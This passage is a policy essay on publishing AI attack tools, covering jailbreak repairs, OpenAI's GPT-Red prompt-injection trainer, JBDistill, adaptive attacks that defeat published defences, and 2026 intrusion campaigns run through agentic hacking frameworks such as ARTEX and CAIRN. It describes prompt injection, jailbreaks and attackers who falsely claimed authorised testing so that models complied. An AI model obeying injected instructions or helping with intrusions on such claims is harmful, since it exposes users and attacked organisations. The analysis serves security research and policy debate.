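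Whether the Amazon researchers had found a flaw at all is also disputed. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read the report, says the researchers asked the model to fix some code and then, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes (quoted in Willison, 2026). She argues that this ability "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs". A vendor that patches a server rarely faces this problem, because customers don't need the flaw for their own work. Anthropic's tests also showed that several weaker models could write the same demonstration, so the jailbreak gave attackers little or no added capability. If both claims are right, the repair made the model less useful to programmers while removing very little danger.

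Even a block rate above 99% would be poor for a software patch, which should stop a known exploit every time. Willison wrote of an earlier Claude model that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade". Anthropic replies that the few responses that still get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. It also accepts that making a model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. When it suspended Fable 5, Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That is a reasonable objection to recalls, but it implies that developers will always be selling models with some unrepaired flaws.

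### How attacks become training data and tests

People can use an attack library's log to improve a model as well as to exploit it. Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asked it to write new attacks, which they added to the training data for their classifiers. The defence therefore benefited from other people's jailbreak discoveries, though this step required only descriptions of the techniques and not a ready-made tool for each one.

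OpenAI used an attack model on a much larger scale. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read. The victim is usually the agent's user, whereas in an ordinary jailbreak the user is trying to get past the safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red when an attack worked and the defenders when they resisted and still finished their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

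On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of that model, failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that the model's general abilities did not suffer and that it did not start refusing legitimate requests, but gives no refusal rates. The company also says that training GPT-Red took as much computing as some of its largest training runs of this type, which few other developers could afford.

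GPT-5.6 Sol failed only 0.05% of the time against GPT-Red's direct injections, but this is less impressive because the model had trained on attacks from the same source. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.3, yet the stronger GPT-Red could still break nearly all of the models it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. Researchers whom Willison quotes expect defence against prompt injection to remain a game of "whack-a-mole" unless models learn to distinguish their own instructions from other people's text.

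OpenAI did not release GPT-Red. It says that its attack models are internal only, and that it keeps GPT-Red separate from its products so that malicious users cannot get the abilities trained into the model. OECD's *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, also records the decision not to release it publicly. GPT-Red is therefore a clear case of a developer using a powerful attack tool to repair its models without publishing the tool.

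Attacks can also serve as regression tests, which programmers rerun after every change to check that an old fault has not come back. An attack library that writes new requests for each target is hard to use this way, because a better score might only mean that the attacks were weaker in that run. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) solve this problem in *Jailbreak Distillation* with JBDistill, which turns the output of published attacks into a fixed set of prompts. They started with 200 harmful requests, ran attacks based on them against four small open-weight models, and selected 500 of the resulting prompts. They made one set from single-message attacks and another from attacks that use longer conversations, with four published methods for each.

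When the researchers favoured single-message prompts that had worked on the most models, the resulting set succeeded 81.8% of the time against ten models not used to build it, compared with 53.1% for a random selection. But this set left out more than a fifth of the original harmful requests, so a developer's model could pass it and still have an untested weakness. A set chosen by a different rule covered all 200 requests and succeeded almost as often, at 80.3%.

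A developer can run the same 500 prompts before and after retraining for a fair comparison, and repeat the process with newer attacks once models have learned to resist those prompts. JBDistill is good evidence for publishing attack methods, because the researchers, most of them at Microsoft, could use other people's methods instead of inventing their own. It also shows that a jailbreak found on a small public model often works on a larger commercial one.

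### What it means when defences fail

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

Opponents of publishing attack tools can argue that defenders often cannot repair the flaws these tools reveal, since so many defences fail under serious attack. The tools would then stay useful to attackers for longer than an exploit for a flaw that has a patch. Publishing a jailbreak with an unreliable repair might leave users worse off than publishing neither.

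Supporters can answer that the defences were already weak before Nasr and colleagues attacked them. The defences' designers had mostly tested them on fixed collections of old jailbreaks or with general attacks not tailored to the defence. A business that trusted the published results might have given an AI agent access to its email, believing that prompt injection was solved. On this view, public attack tools have done harm mainly by being too weak, which gave defenders false confidence.

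The supporters' answer is a persuasive case for strong testing and for publishing the results, but a weaker one for giving everyone the software. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can build powerful attacks themselves, and readers didn't need to be able to repeat the attacks to learn that the 12 defences had failed. However, anyone outside these companies who wants to check their claims needs attacks of similar strength. A university group without access to GPT-Red has to build its own tool or use a public one.

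Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence alone, while a company like Anthropic uses several together and can watch for repeated attempts. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a single defence than against the combined defences of a large hosted model. Smaller developers are less likely to have several defences, or staff who can train a new classifier in three weeks. The same published jailbreak may also work on their models. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 protected its own customers, but every other developer whose model had a similar weakness still had to find and repair it separately.

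## Open-source AI hacking frameworks and the attacks of 2026

In the second half of 2026, hackers attacked organisations with ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. Developers had published these AI hacking frameworks as penetration-testing tools that anyone could download, much as Moore had published Metasploit. The attacks are therefore the most direct test so far of the security field's habit of giving such tools to everyone. No company could protect all the organisations attacked by repairing one product, as Anthropic could protect its customers when researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. The attacks provide evidence on whether attackers already had the capability, whether defenders repair the weaknesses that a tool exploits, and whether restriction fails. They provide much less evidence on whether defenders needed these particular tools or whether publicity forces repairs.

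### What the frameworks automate

A Metasploit user has to choose an exploit and a payload that suit the target. With an AI hacking framework, the user names a target and a goal, such as getting into a company's network, and language-model agents choose the methods. Sabin (2026) explains in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* that the agents plan the attack, search for weaknesses and test possible ways in. They share their findings and change their approach when something fails, so they can work around the clock with little supervision. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls these programs "agentic offensive frameworks", as does the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

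*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes how CAIRN runs as a loop. In each round, the model reviews what it has confirmed, chooses one action and carries it out, and the framework records the result as a new fact. The loop ends when the model concludes that it has reached the goal, when it runs out of options or when the operator stops it. ARTEX divides the work among more agents, with a main agent coordinating planners and workers (KIberblick, *ARTEX*, 2026). The agents share information, so if one finds a password, the others can use it.

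The user connects a language model of their choice to the framework. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's tracking of attackers, told ABC News that the model is like a car's engine and the framework like the chassis and wheels.

In the campaigns that investigators had documented by early December, humans still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The frameworks mainly save the operator's time, which used to limit how many targets one person could attack at once.

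### The recorded campaigns

The most detailed record concerns CAIRN. It is *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team found that Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and gained access or took data at 10 of them. The researchers think one person or a small team ran all the operations, and assess with moderate confidence that the purpose was to gather intelligence for China.

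Zorz reports that the attackers often typed little more than the target's domain name and a one-line goal. The shortest operation lasted 20 minutes and the longest more than 50 hours. The targets included semiconductor suppliers, defence policy organisations and human rights groups. At a US teachers' union, the framework logged access to more than a million members' records. A language model can log a success it has not achieved, so confirmation from the victim would be firmer evidence. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes that the number of organisations is a minimum, because Unit 42 could not link every operation to a target.

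CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a larger campaign by a China-linked group that the company calls Vapor Panda. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days in October. CrowdStrike could see the attacks in unusual detail because the machine controlling them sometimes exposed the group's target files and the AI agents' transcripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). No government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings when Bot Mutiny summarised them.

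"Targeted" can mean anything from a scan to a successful theft. KIberblick reports that CrowdStrike confirmed attacker activity inside nine organisations after break-ins, and that at least twelve more faced password guessing and scans for login details. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, gives a far higher figure of 140 compromised targets in the headline. Nine is the safer figure for serious intrusions, but it is probably a minimum because CrowdStrike could see the controller's files only some of the time.

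Attackers therefore got into about half of the known CAIRN targets but, on the confirmed figures, fewer than 5% of the ARTEX targets. The difference doesn't show that CAIRN is the better tool, because its operators could spend two days on one organisation and the two firms counted differently. Unit 42 counted any unauthorised access or retrieval of data, while CrowdStrike's nine cases are those where it confirmed what the attackers did after getting in.

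Microsoft found a third large campaign, in which a group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX in an attack on ConnectWise, a maker of software for managing other companies' computers. The Hacker News reports that the group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts and, in several cases, gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

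The three-hour figure became the best-known fact about ARTEX after the FBI repeated it on 13 November, in an alert that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints. The alert cites another source for the figure, but its wording closely matches Microsoft's, so both reports probably describe the same finding. The group had also taken over identities that ConnectWise's applications used to reach its customers. An attacker who starts with a trusted supplier's identity has less work than one without it, so three hours is a poor estimate of how long ARTEX would usually need.

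Criminals also used the frameworks to make money. The FBI's alert describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which the attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people. Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal customers' credentials for AI models. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that the groups then ran their agents on the stolen accounts to search for more credentials. The Hacker News reports that the Russian security company Kaspersky found attackers using CyberStrikeAI inside the networks of educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. Less public detail is available about PentAGI, but Google has seen hackers using it and CISA includes it in its list of frameworks.

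Governments have confirmed such attacks but have not given a total. CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving the frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, but did not separate attempts from break-ins. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency has confirmed five attacks that involved AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Italy's incident response team reported agents that combined minor weaknesses into complex attacks and wrote malicious code as they went. It warned that even loosely organised attackers could now operate at a scale that used to require skilled staff and money.

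### What counts of exposed consoles measure

Each ARTEX installation has a console, a control page that the user opens in a browser. Some users leave this page reachable from the open internet, and companies that scan the internet can count these exposed consoles. The published counts vary widely.

| Source | Period | Tools | Exposed instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Early November | ARTEX | 1,465 |
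| Shadowserver Foundation | 23 November | 15 frameworks | About 4,200 |
| The Hacker News | 1 June to 24 November | ARTEX | 8,427 |

The scanning company Censys reported the lowest figure, in Lake's *ARTEX* (2026). Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) covers more tools and a later date. ARTEX and AntiFox, a modified copy of it, made up three-quarters of the instances on 22 November, which works out to roughly 2,600 for ARTEX alone. Differences between the two scanners may explain part of the increase since Censys's count, but the Swiss agency also said the number of AI agents reachable from the internet had almost doubled since October.

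The count of 8,427 is cumulative, so it includes consoles that had disappeared by the end of the period, and someone who moved ARTEX between five rented servers might be counted five times. Daily counts have a different weakness: they can change suddenly. PentestCode, another framework, tripled to more than 600 instances in a day, while PentAGI fell from over 400 to under 200 in less than a week. A few users starting or stopping many copies could explain changes that fast.

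All of these counts miss users who protect their consoles properly, and they include researchers and authorised testers. Shadowserver can identify some of the attackers because it also runs honeypots, decoy computers that record the traffic they receive. Between 9 and 23 November, more than 80 internet addresses running the frameworks sent traffic to these decoys. That is a small fraction of 4,200, but the other users could still include attackers, because an attacker who chooses specific targets, as Vapor Panda did, has no reason to contact a decoy.

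### The withdrawals and the surviving copies

ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July 2026, according to The Hacker News, or in August, according to Greig. The FBI traced malicious use back to at least August. On 8 October the author, who uses the name Autumn-27, published a statement denying any connection with the attacks. Cox quotes the author calling the misuse "entirely counter to my original intent". The author removed the code, stopped updating the public version and said that ARTEX would become closed source.

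The spread continued after the removal. About 90% of the exposed consoles (7,596 of 8,427) first appeared after it. The FBI found ARTEX still available through modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. AntiFox grew from a handful of exposed instances to around 200 within a week in November. The original interface was in Chinese, but Microsoft says other developers have published versions in other languages, so copying probably brought in users the author had not reached.

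Some people openly keep ARTEX available. Cox (2026) interviewed several who were distributing it on GitHub. The title, *I’m not going to remove the repository*, comes from one person's refusal to stop.

Microsoft described the ConnectWise attack on 21 October, CrowdStrike published its findings on 29 October and the FBI issued its alert two weeks later. Each announcement showed potential attackers that ARTEX worked and gave researchers a reason to install it, so its growing popularity should not be attributed to the withdrawal. Use might have grown even faster if the author had kept the code online and kept improving it.

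The Chinese security firm ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September and discontinued the open-source version in November because attackers were abusing it. The Hacker News reports that the project had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars on GitHub before its removal. A fork is a copy that another user can keep and change, and a star is a bookmark, so neither figure shows how many people ran the tool. The forks make the tool harder to withdraw because each is a possible source of new copies, and independent forks were still accessible after ThreatBook removed its own version.

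ThreatBook warned people to question the safety of any surviving copies. That advice is sensible, but it deters honest users more than criminals. A testing company would hesitate to run a stranger's unmaintained program on a client's network, whereas a criminal using rented servers and other people's passwords has less to lose. Withdrawing a tool late can therefore stop careful testers from using it while attackers continue to do so.

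An AI attack tool can also improve after its author abandons it. An old exploit becomes less useful as people install the patch for it, but someone with an abandoned copy of ARTEX can make it more capable by connecting a newer language model.

### Old flaws and known defences

Security companies say the agents did not discover new kinds of weakness. Meyers told ABC News that the systems are "not magic" and that defenders know how to stop them. The flaws Unit 42 listed in the CAIRN campaign were familiar, such as default passwords, missing checks on who may see a record, and old, publicly known software flaws. The researchers concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks and the range of targets without making the attacks more complex, and that patching still worked. CISA took a similar view.

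This is good news for organisations with the staff to fix their systems, but less encouraging for the defender-benefit argument, because defenders have already had time to repair old flaws. Kenna's customers left many machines unpatched for months, and an agent needs only hours to exploit a flaw.

Greater volume is also harmful in itself. Suppose one organisation in 20 has a weakness that a competent attacker could find. An attacker with time to try 20 organisations will get into one on average. If a framework lets the same person try 200, the average rises to 10, even though the attacker is no more skilled and the flaws are no newer.

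The agents do set off alarms, because they send many requests in quick succession. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that this could make the attacks easier to detect, but that a thief may not care as long as the data is gone before anyone responds. Companies that investigate break-ins were also so busy in November that some were turning clients away.

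Trent (2026) reports in *ARTEX at Scale* that Vapor Panda's agents deliberately avoided machines with endpoint protection, software that watches each computer for suspicious behaviour. That supports Meyers's view that known defences work. It also means that an organisation with protection on most of its computers can still lose data through the ones it forgot.

The FBI's latest advice keeps the old defences but changes how organisations should run them. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice from 5 December, recommends that systems cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. ("Super Intelligence" is the government's new term for AI.) The notice also warns against fixing flaws only in order of severity, since agents combine several minor ones to reach something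 important. A weak setting on an old supplier portal, for example, might look trivial but be the first step towards the customer database.

Bejtlich's "security one percent" can follow these instructions much more easily than a small organisation can, because a small organisation has to find its own forgotten portals and weak passwords.

### What the frameworks gave attackers

Vapor Panda had been active since 2021, well before ARTEX existed. KIberblick reports that CrowdStrike thinks the group adopted the tool to gain more footholds in less time, rather than for a new purpose. A supporter of publication could reasonably say that the group already knew how to break into a foreign ministry. But it may not have had enough skilled people to pursue 200 organisations in 11 days without the tool, so working at that scale may itself have been an added capability.

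The benefit to beginners could be larger, but the evidence for it is weaker. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks. Meyers says that would-be hackers who once lacked the ability now need only the intent. However, the best-documented campaigns involved skilled attackers. The CAIRN attackers used a modified version of the framework with a set of exploitation skills that the public project lacks. For one target, a supplier of semiconductor equipment, they gave the agents addresses and shared passwords that somebody must have collected beforehand.

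Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, describes a group between these two, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. He says ARTEX lets smaller groups run several intrusions at once, on a scale they could not manage before. His claim is more specific than the one about beginners, and it is based on Amazon's own investigation.

Publishing the frameworks was also only part of the cause, because the language models carry out much of the hacking. The CAIRN attackers ran 13 operations on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and 12 on two versions of DeepSeek V4. They seem to have compared the models and used the stronger version of DeepSeek on targets that the cheaper one had failed to breach. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told Sabin that open-weight models were approaching the abilities of the best closed ones, and that organisations suffer when attackers combine them with tools like ARTEX.

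The attackers told the models that every job was authorised security testing, and neither Zhipu's model nor DeepSeek's refused. The FBI found that cheap DeepSeek models were the most used on ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, partly because they had no visible safeguards when users described the work as penetration testing. A model can't verify from the user's description alone that the target system's owner has agreed to the test.

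It is hard to say how long attackers would have needed to build their own frameworks. CAIRN's basic loop is simple, and the attackers who used it could evidently write additions to it. Google had noticed in September that the more advanced groups were starting to give models whole tasks instead of asking them questions. But the small model that Riegler and colleagues tested depended on its hand-built components. A capable group might have assembled something similar within months, but less capable groups could start using ARTEX the day they downloaded it.

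An attack still costs money when the framework is free. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens for planning alone. Input tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads, and its provider usually charges for them. This cost helps explain why the groups that Amazon studied stole access to AI models. Model providers also have a chance to cut attackers off, unless the attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines.

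### The missing record of defensive use

Penetration testers have an obvious use for software that can examine a whole network continuously. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) describes ARTEX as the kind of program that security teams run against their own defences, and Shadowserver describes the frameworks it tracks in the same way. The best support for this use is the FBI's December notice, which explains that traditional tests are only periodic and measure resistance to attackers who work at human speed. The FBI recommends automated testing to find routes to greater access before automated attackers do.

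That recommendation is a stronger argument for automated testing than for open publication. The FBI does not recommend ARTEX, and an organisation could buy a managed service instead. A public tool would still help organisations that cannot afford one. But, as with the older tools, nobody has published a count of the weaknesses that defenders found with these frameworks and then fixed.

Honest testers also have to control the agents. During the CAIRN campaign, the attackers overwrote a live ballot document at an industry standards body. A tester who gave similar software too much freedom could do the same kind of damage to the records of a client who had agreed only to a test. People who need an automated tester because they lack experience may be the least able to set safe limits for it.

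Most specialists who have commented on ARTEX have discussed how to stop it, without saying whether its author should have published it. The author condemned the misuse but denied responsibility for other people's crimes. Guillaume Valadon, head of cybersecurity research at the security company GitGuardian, said the tool is so easy to use that even his grandmother could manage it. Such ease of use would help an overworked administrator as much as a criminal.

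The attacks provide little support for the claim that publicity forces repairs. ARTEX exploits whatever mistakes each system's owner has made, so no single vendor is responsible for them, and many of these mistakes have had known fixes for years. The official warnings may have persuaded organisations to act, but outsiders cannot check whether the targeted agencies have since fixed their systems, because the FBI did not name them, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

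### Attacks on computers, not on models

In all of these campaigns, the attackers used a language model to attack ordinary networks, websites or cloud accounts. Even the groups that stole access to AI models did so by taking login credentials, not by defeating the models' safeguards. The break-ins are therefore poor evidence about libraries such as garak and PyRIT, which are built to attack the models themselves.

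AI hacking frameworks and model-attack libraries could become more closely connected. Attackers in 2026 had little need for a jailbreak, since the models they preferred complied when attackers falsely claimed to have permission. If developers trained those models to refuse, attackers would have a reason to look for jailbreaks with a model-attack library or to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Stricter models would also refuse to help some of the people responding to the attacks, as happened to Hugging Face's staff.

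## Who uses AI attack tools and how much their numbers matter

Investigators learned about the people who used ARTEX and CAIRN because those people attacked somebody. A tester who ran ARTEX on a client's network with permission, or a student who tried it on an old laptop, would have left no victim to report an attack. Most of the evidence about users therefore comes from neighbouring groups: people who jailbreak chatbots, criminals who buy AI services, and customers banned by an AI company. None of the studies of these groups asked users of garak, Heretic or ARTEX why they had downloaded the tool.

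### People who jailbreak chatbots

The best evidence on motives comes from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), a survey of ordinary chatbot users. It screened 3,270 British adults in mid-2024 and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter of the 906 had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had deliberately refused to give. Of these, 129 wanted to explore its limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted particular information, and some had more than one reason. One participant needed a gory scene for a book they were writing with a chatbot's help.

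The questionnaire offered only those three motives and a space for others, so someone checking an employer's chatbot would probably have ticked "limits". Some people who said they wanted information may also have had a criminal purpose they would not admit. Still, most of these people do not seem to have been defending or attacking anything. They had also done much less than install an attack tool, since rephrasing a refused question was enough to be counted.

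Enthusiasts gave similar reasons when chatbots were new. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in the two months after ChatGPT's release, starting with the most active participants in online discussions and asking each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Curiosity and fun motivated most of them, and some worried about the harm that models could do. All said they meant no harm, but Inie and colleagues acknowledge that a criminal would have been unlikely to admit harmful intent.

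The interviews are more useful as evidence about the jailbreaks themselves. A few enthusiasts publicly collected jailbreaks that other people had discovered. Model developers used these collections to find gaps in their safeguards, so people who were only playing with the models helped to defend them.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sources over a year. Of the 7,308 accounts that had shared a prompt of any kind, 803 had shared a jailbreak, and 632 of those did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most active produced 36 jailbreaks in 250 days. Some Discord users asked others to keep their prompts off public sites to avoid detection, which also kept the prompts from developers who could have fixed the flaws. The jailbreak figures leave out everyone who copied a jailbreak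 but never posted one.

Ordinary users do not appear to invent complicated attacks. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) gathered 2.2 million conversations, some from hacking conferences, and compared a sample on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. Jailbreaks barely differed from normal chat, but the definition of a jailbreak was crude. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the chatbot's words as toxic. That includes an exchange of insults and misses a polite request for a dangerous recipe.

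Creo and colleagues warn that this apparent ceiling could break if researchers publish more sophisticated attacks that laypeople can copy. A library of model attacks may therefore add a lot to what the curious people who could not have devised the attacks can do, even if most of them use it only to amuse themselves.

### Criminal buyers and sellers

Criminals can benefit from an attack tool without running it themselves. *Malla* (2024) describes sellers who put a simple interface on a commercial model, or on an open-weight model without safeguards, and sell it as a service that writes malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. One seller who knows how to defeat a model's safeguards can equip hundreds of customers, none of whom are counted in a tool's downloads.

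WormGPT is the best-known name in this trade. Its creator shut down the original in 2023, but sellers have used the name ever since. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* gives typical prices of €60 to €100 a month and cites researchers who found that the new versions were adaptations of existing models. Rapid7, which owns Metasploit, says many of them are little more than an interface to a commercial model. ThreatDown, another security company, traced the infrastructure behind some of the most active criminal tools and found that they rented their models from mainstream providers, which can cut the sellers off if they notice them.

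There are few figures for the number of buyers. Briefly's *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops* repeats an estimate by the security company Group-IB that several sellers of criminal models had more than 1,000 users between them. The estimate comes from a company that sells protection, and it covers only models that the sellers ran themselves. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found open-source software among the AI tools advertised on criminal markets, but did not check whether the tools worked as claimed.

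Resale of model access is not in itself evidence of crime. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a grey market that sells discounted access without geographical restrictions, partly because researchers and students cannot afford the official prices. The sellers break the providers' terms, but a student may buy from them only to finish a thesis.

The largest study of criminal forums, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), found little sign that AI has helped beginners become criminals. It drew on more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. AI mostly helped people who were already skilled, and mostly with ordinary programming. Beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of AI coding assistants. Hughes and colleagues also think jailbroken models matter less as hacking teachers than people have claimed, because newcomers value the company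 of other hackers as much as the knowledge.

The study appeared in March 2026, months before the ARTEX attacks, and does not cover state hackers or organised crime. It also supports the case for publication less than it might seem to. If beginners want a tool that works without much understanding, an AI hacking framework suits them far better than a chatbot that writes code. Hughes and colleagues had imagined a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box" as the most disruptive case, and they identify the tedious work of collecting money and dealing with customers as a major obstacle to growth. ARTEX automates much of the technical work of such a gang, but not those tasks.

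### The accounts that Anthropic banned

AI companies can see what their own customers ask for, which forum studies cannot show. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to match the user's actions to MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. It can show how attackers differ from one another, but not what share of users are attackers, because Anthropic had judged every account malicious.

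Most of them were preparing attacks. About 69% sought help building tools such as malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used the model to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk out of 100, based on the user's apparent intent and skill, what the model could contribute, and the actual or potential consequences. Those 54 accounts averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

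Users' skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation (0.28²). This fits the argument in Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) that people can increasingly do things they lack the skill to do. The finding is limited because Claude itself graded each user's skill from the user's requests, and because the score measures risk, not damage done.

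Guru and colleagues describe only one user in detail, a group that scored the maximum of 100. It broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 attack methods, and dozens of accounts with medium scores each used about as many, but it had connected Claude to open-source penetration-testing tools and let the model run them one after another. Published tools were evidently still useful to an attacker who already had a capable model. Counting attackers would give this group the same weight as someone who asked for help with malware and never infected anybody.

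### Why downloads, stars and forks do not reveal purpose

Popularity figures can be a very misleading substitute for evidence about users. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models on Hugging Face that lacked safeguards, by tracing which models and training data each one came from. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads. It is a general-purpose model with no built-in moderation, which developers adapt for many kinds of products. The total includes anyone who downloaded it to build a recipe assistant as well as anyone who wanted malware. An automated system that downloads the same file every night could also add hundreds of downloads a year.

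Download counts can also understate how many people use a model. Muah.AI, one of the applications Lin and colleagues examined, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, who needed a subscription but didn't have to download a model.

Stars and forks are similarly unreliable evidence of who uses a tool. CyberStrikeAI's 7,400 stars could have come from testers, students, journalists, or security companies that wanted to write detection rules for it. Because stars are public, a careful criminal has good reason to copy the code privately without leaving one.

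The applications people build are more informative. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that ran on models without safeguards, for uses including erotic role-play, unrestricted chat, hacking help and malicious code. Another 229 open-source applications mainly offered unrestricted chat. Even on three criminal forums, erotic role-play was among the main uses, alongside hacking and malicious code. Defensive uses hardly appear in these findings, but the researchers were looking for abuse and would probably have missed a company that privately ran such a model to test its own filters.

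The claim that most users are not defending anything is therefore well supported for people who jailbreak chatbots, and plausible for people who use models without safeguards. The scans of exposed consoles revealed thousands of installations of AI hacking frameworks, but not what most of them were for. There is even less evidence about who uses model-attack libraries. A library that takes an afternoon to set up probably attracts a larger share of professionals than a prompt anyone can paste into a chat window, but that is a guess.

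### A formula for the value of a release

Suppose the claim is true of every AI attack tool. It would still not follow that publishing them does more harm than good. A simple formula shows why:

Net value = D·b·r·(1−s) − A·h·(1−t)

D is the number of defenders who use the tool, and b is the protection each could gain from the flaws it finds. That protection depends on r, the chance that somebody repairs those flaws. A share s of defenders would have had an equivalent tool anyway, so only the remaining 1−s gain anything from publication. A is the number of attackers, h is the harm each can do with the tool, and t is the share of attackers who were already equipped. Protection and harm need the same unit, such as one break-in prevented or caused. Curious users, who neither defend nor attack, add to neither protection nor harm.

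Take an invented tool with 50 defenders, 50 attackers and 900 curious users. Each defender could gain 100 units of protection and each attacker could do 200 units of harm. Of the defenders, 20% already had an equivalent, as did 70% of the attackers. If the chance of repair is 0.8, the results are:

- Protection: 50 × 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3,200
- Harm: 50 × 200 × 0.3 = 3,000

Publication has a net benefit of 200 units, although 95% of the users are not defending anything. If the chance of repair falls to 0.3, protection drops to 1,200 units and publication does a net harm of 1,800, even though the users are the same. Removing all 900 curious users would raise the defenders' share from 5% to 50% without changing either result.

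Restricting access directly changes the numbers of defenders and attackers. The table is based on the assumption that a restriction lets through 90% of the defenders and half of the attackers.

| | Chance of repair 0.8 | Chance of repair 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | +200 | −1,800 |
| Restricted release | +1,380 | −420 |

Restricting access improves the score in both columns, but where repairs are unlikely, a restricted release still scores −420, which is worse than the zero for keeping the tool private. To reach zero, the restriction would have to keep out 64% of the attackers without keeping out any more defenders.

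A poorly designed restriction could be worse than none. If it turned away half the defenders and only a tenth of the attackers, the +200 in the table would become −1,100. Riegler and colleagues fear that vetting would have this effect.

The positive result for open release is also fragile. It disappears if the chance of repair falls from 0.8 to 0.75, or if the share of attackers who were already equipped falls from 70% to 68%. Nobody knows either figure that precisely for a real tool, so the formula cannot settle whether to release one. It is more useful for showing where people disagree. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, holds that the defender-benefit argument won the disputes over Metasploit and other dual-use security tools because it was correct. Someone could accept that and still oppose a new tool if they thought its users were less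 likely to get flaws repaired or that fewer attackers already had an equivalent.

### What averages hide

The invented defenders all gain the same amount, which is unrealistic. If one of them were instead an engineer with no equivalent tool, working on a model with millions of customers, a repair would be worth far more, say 10,000 units. At a repair chance of 0.8, that engineer would contribute 8,000 units, more than twice the total from the original 50 defenders. Harm is just as uneven, as Vapor Panda's campaign against more than 200 organisations showed. An engineer like this is more likely to use a model-attack library, while an attacker like Vapor Panda is more likely to use an AI hacking framework.

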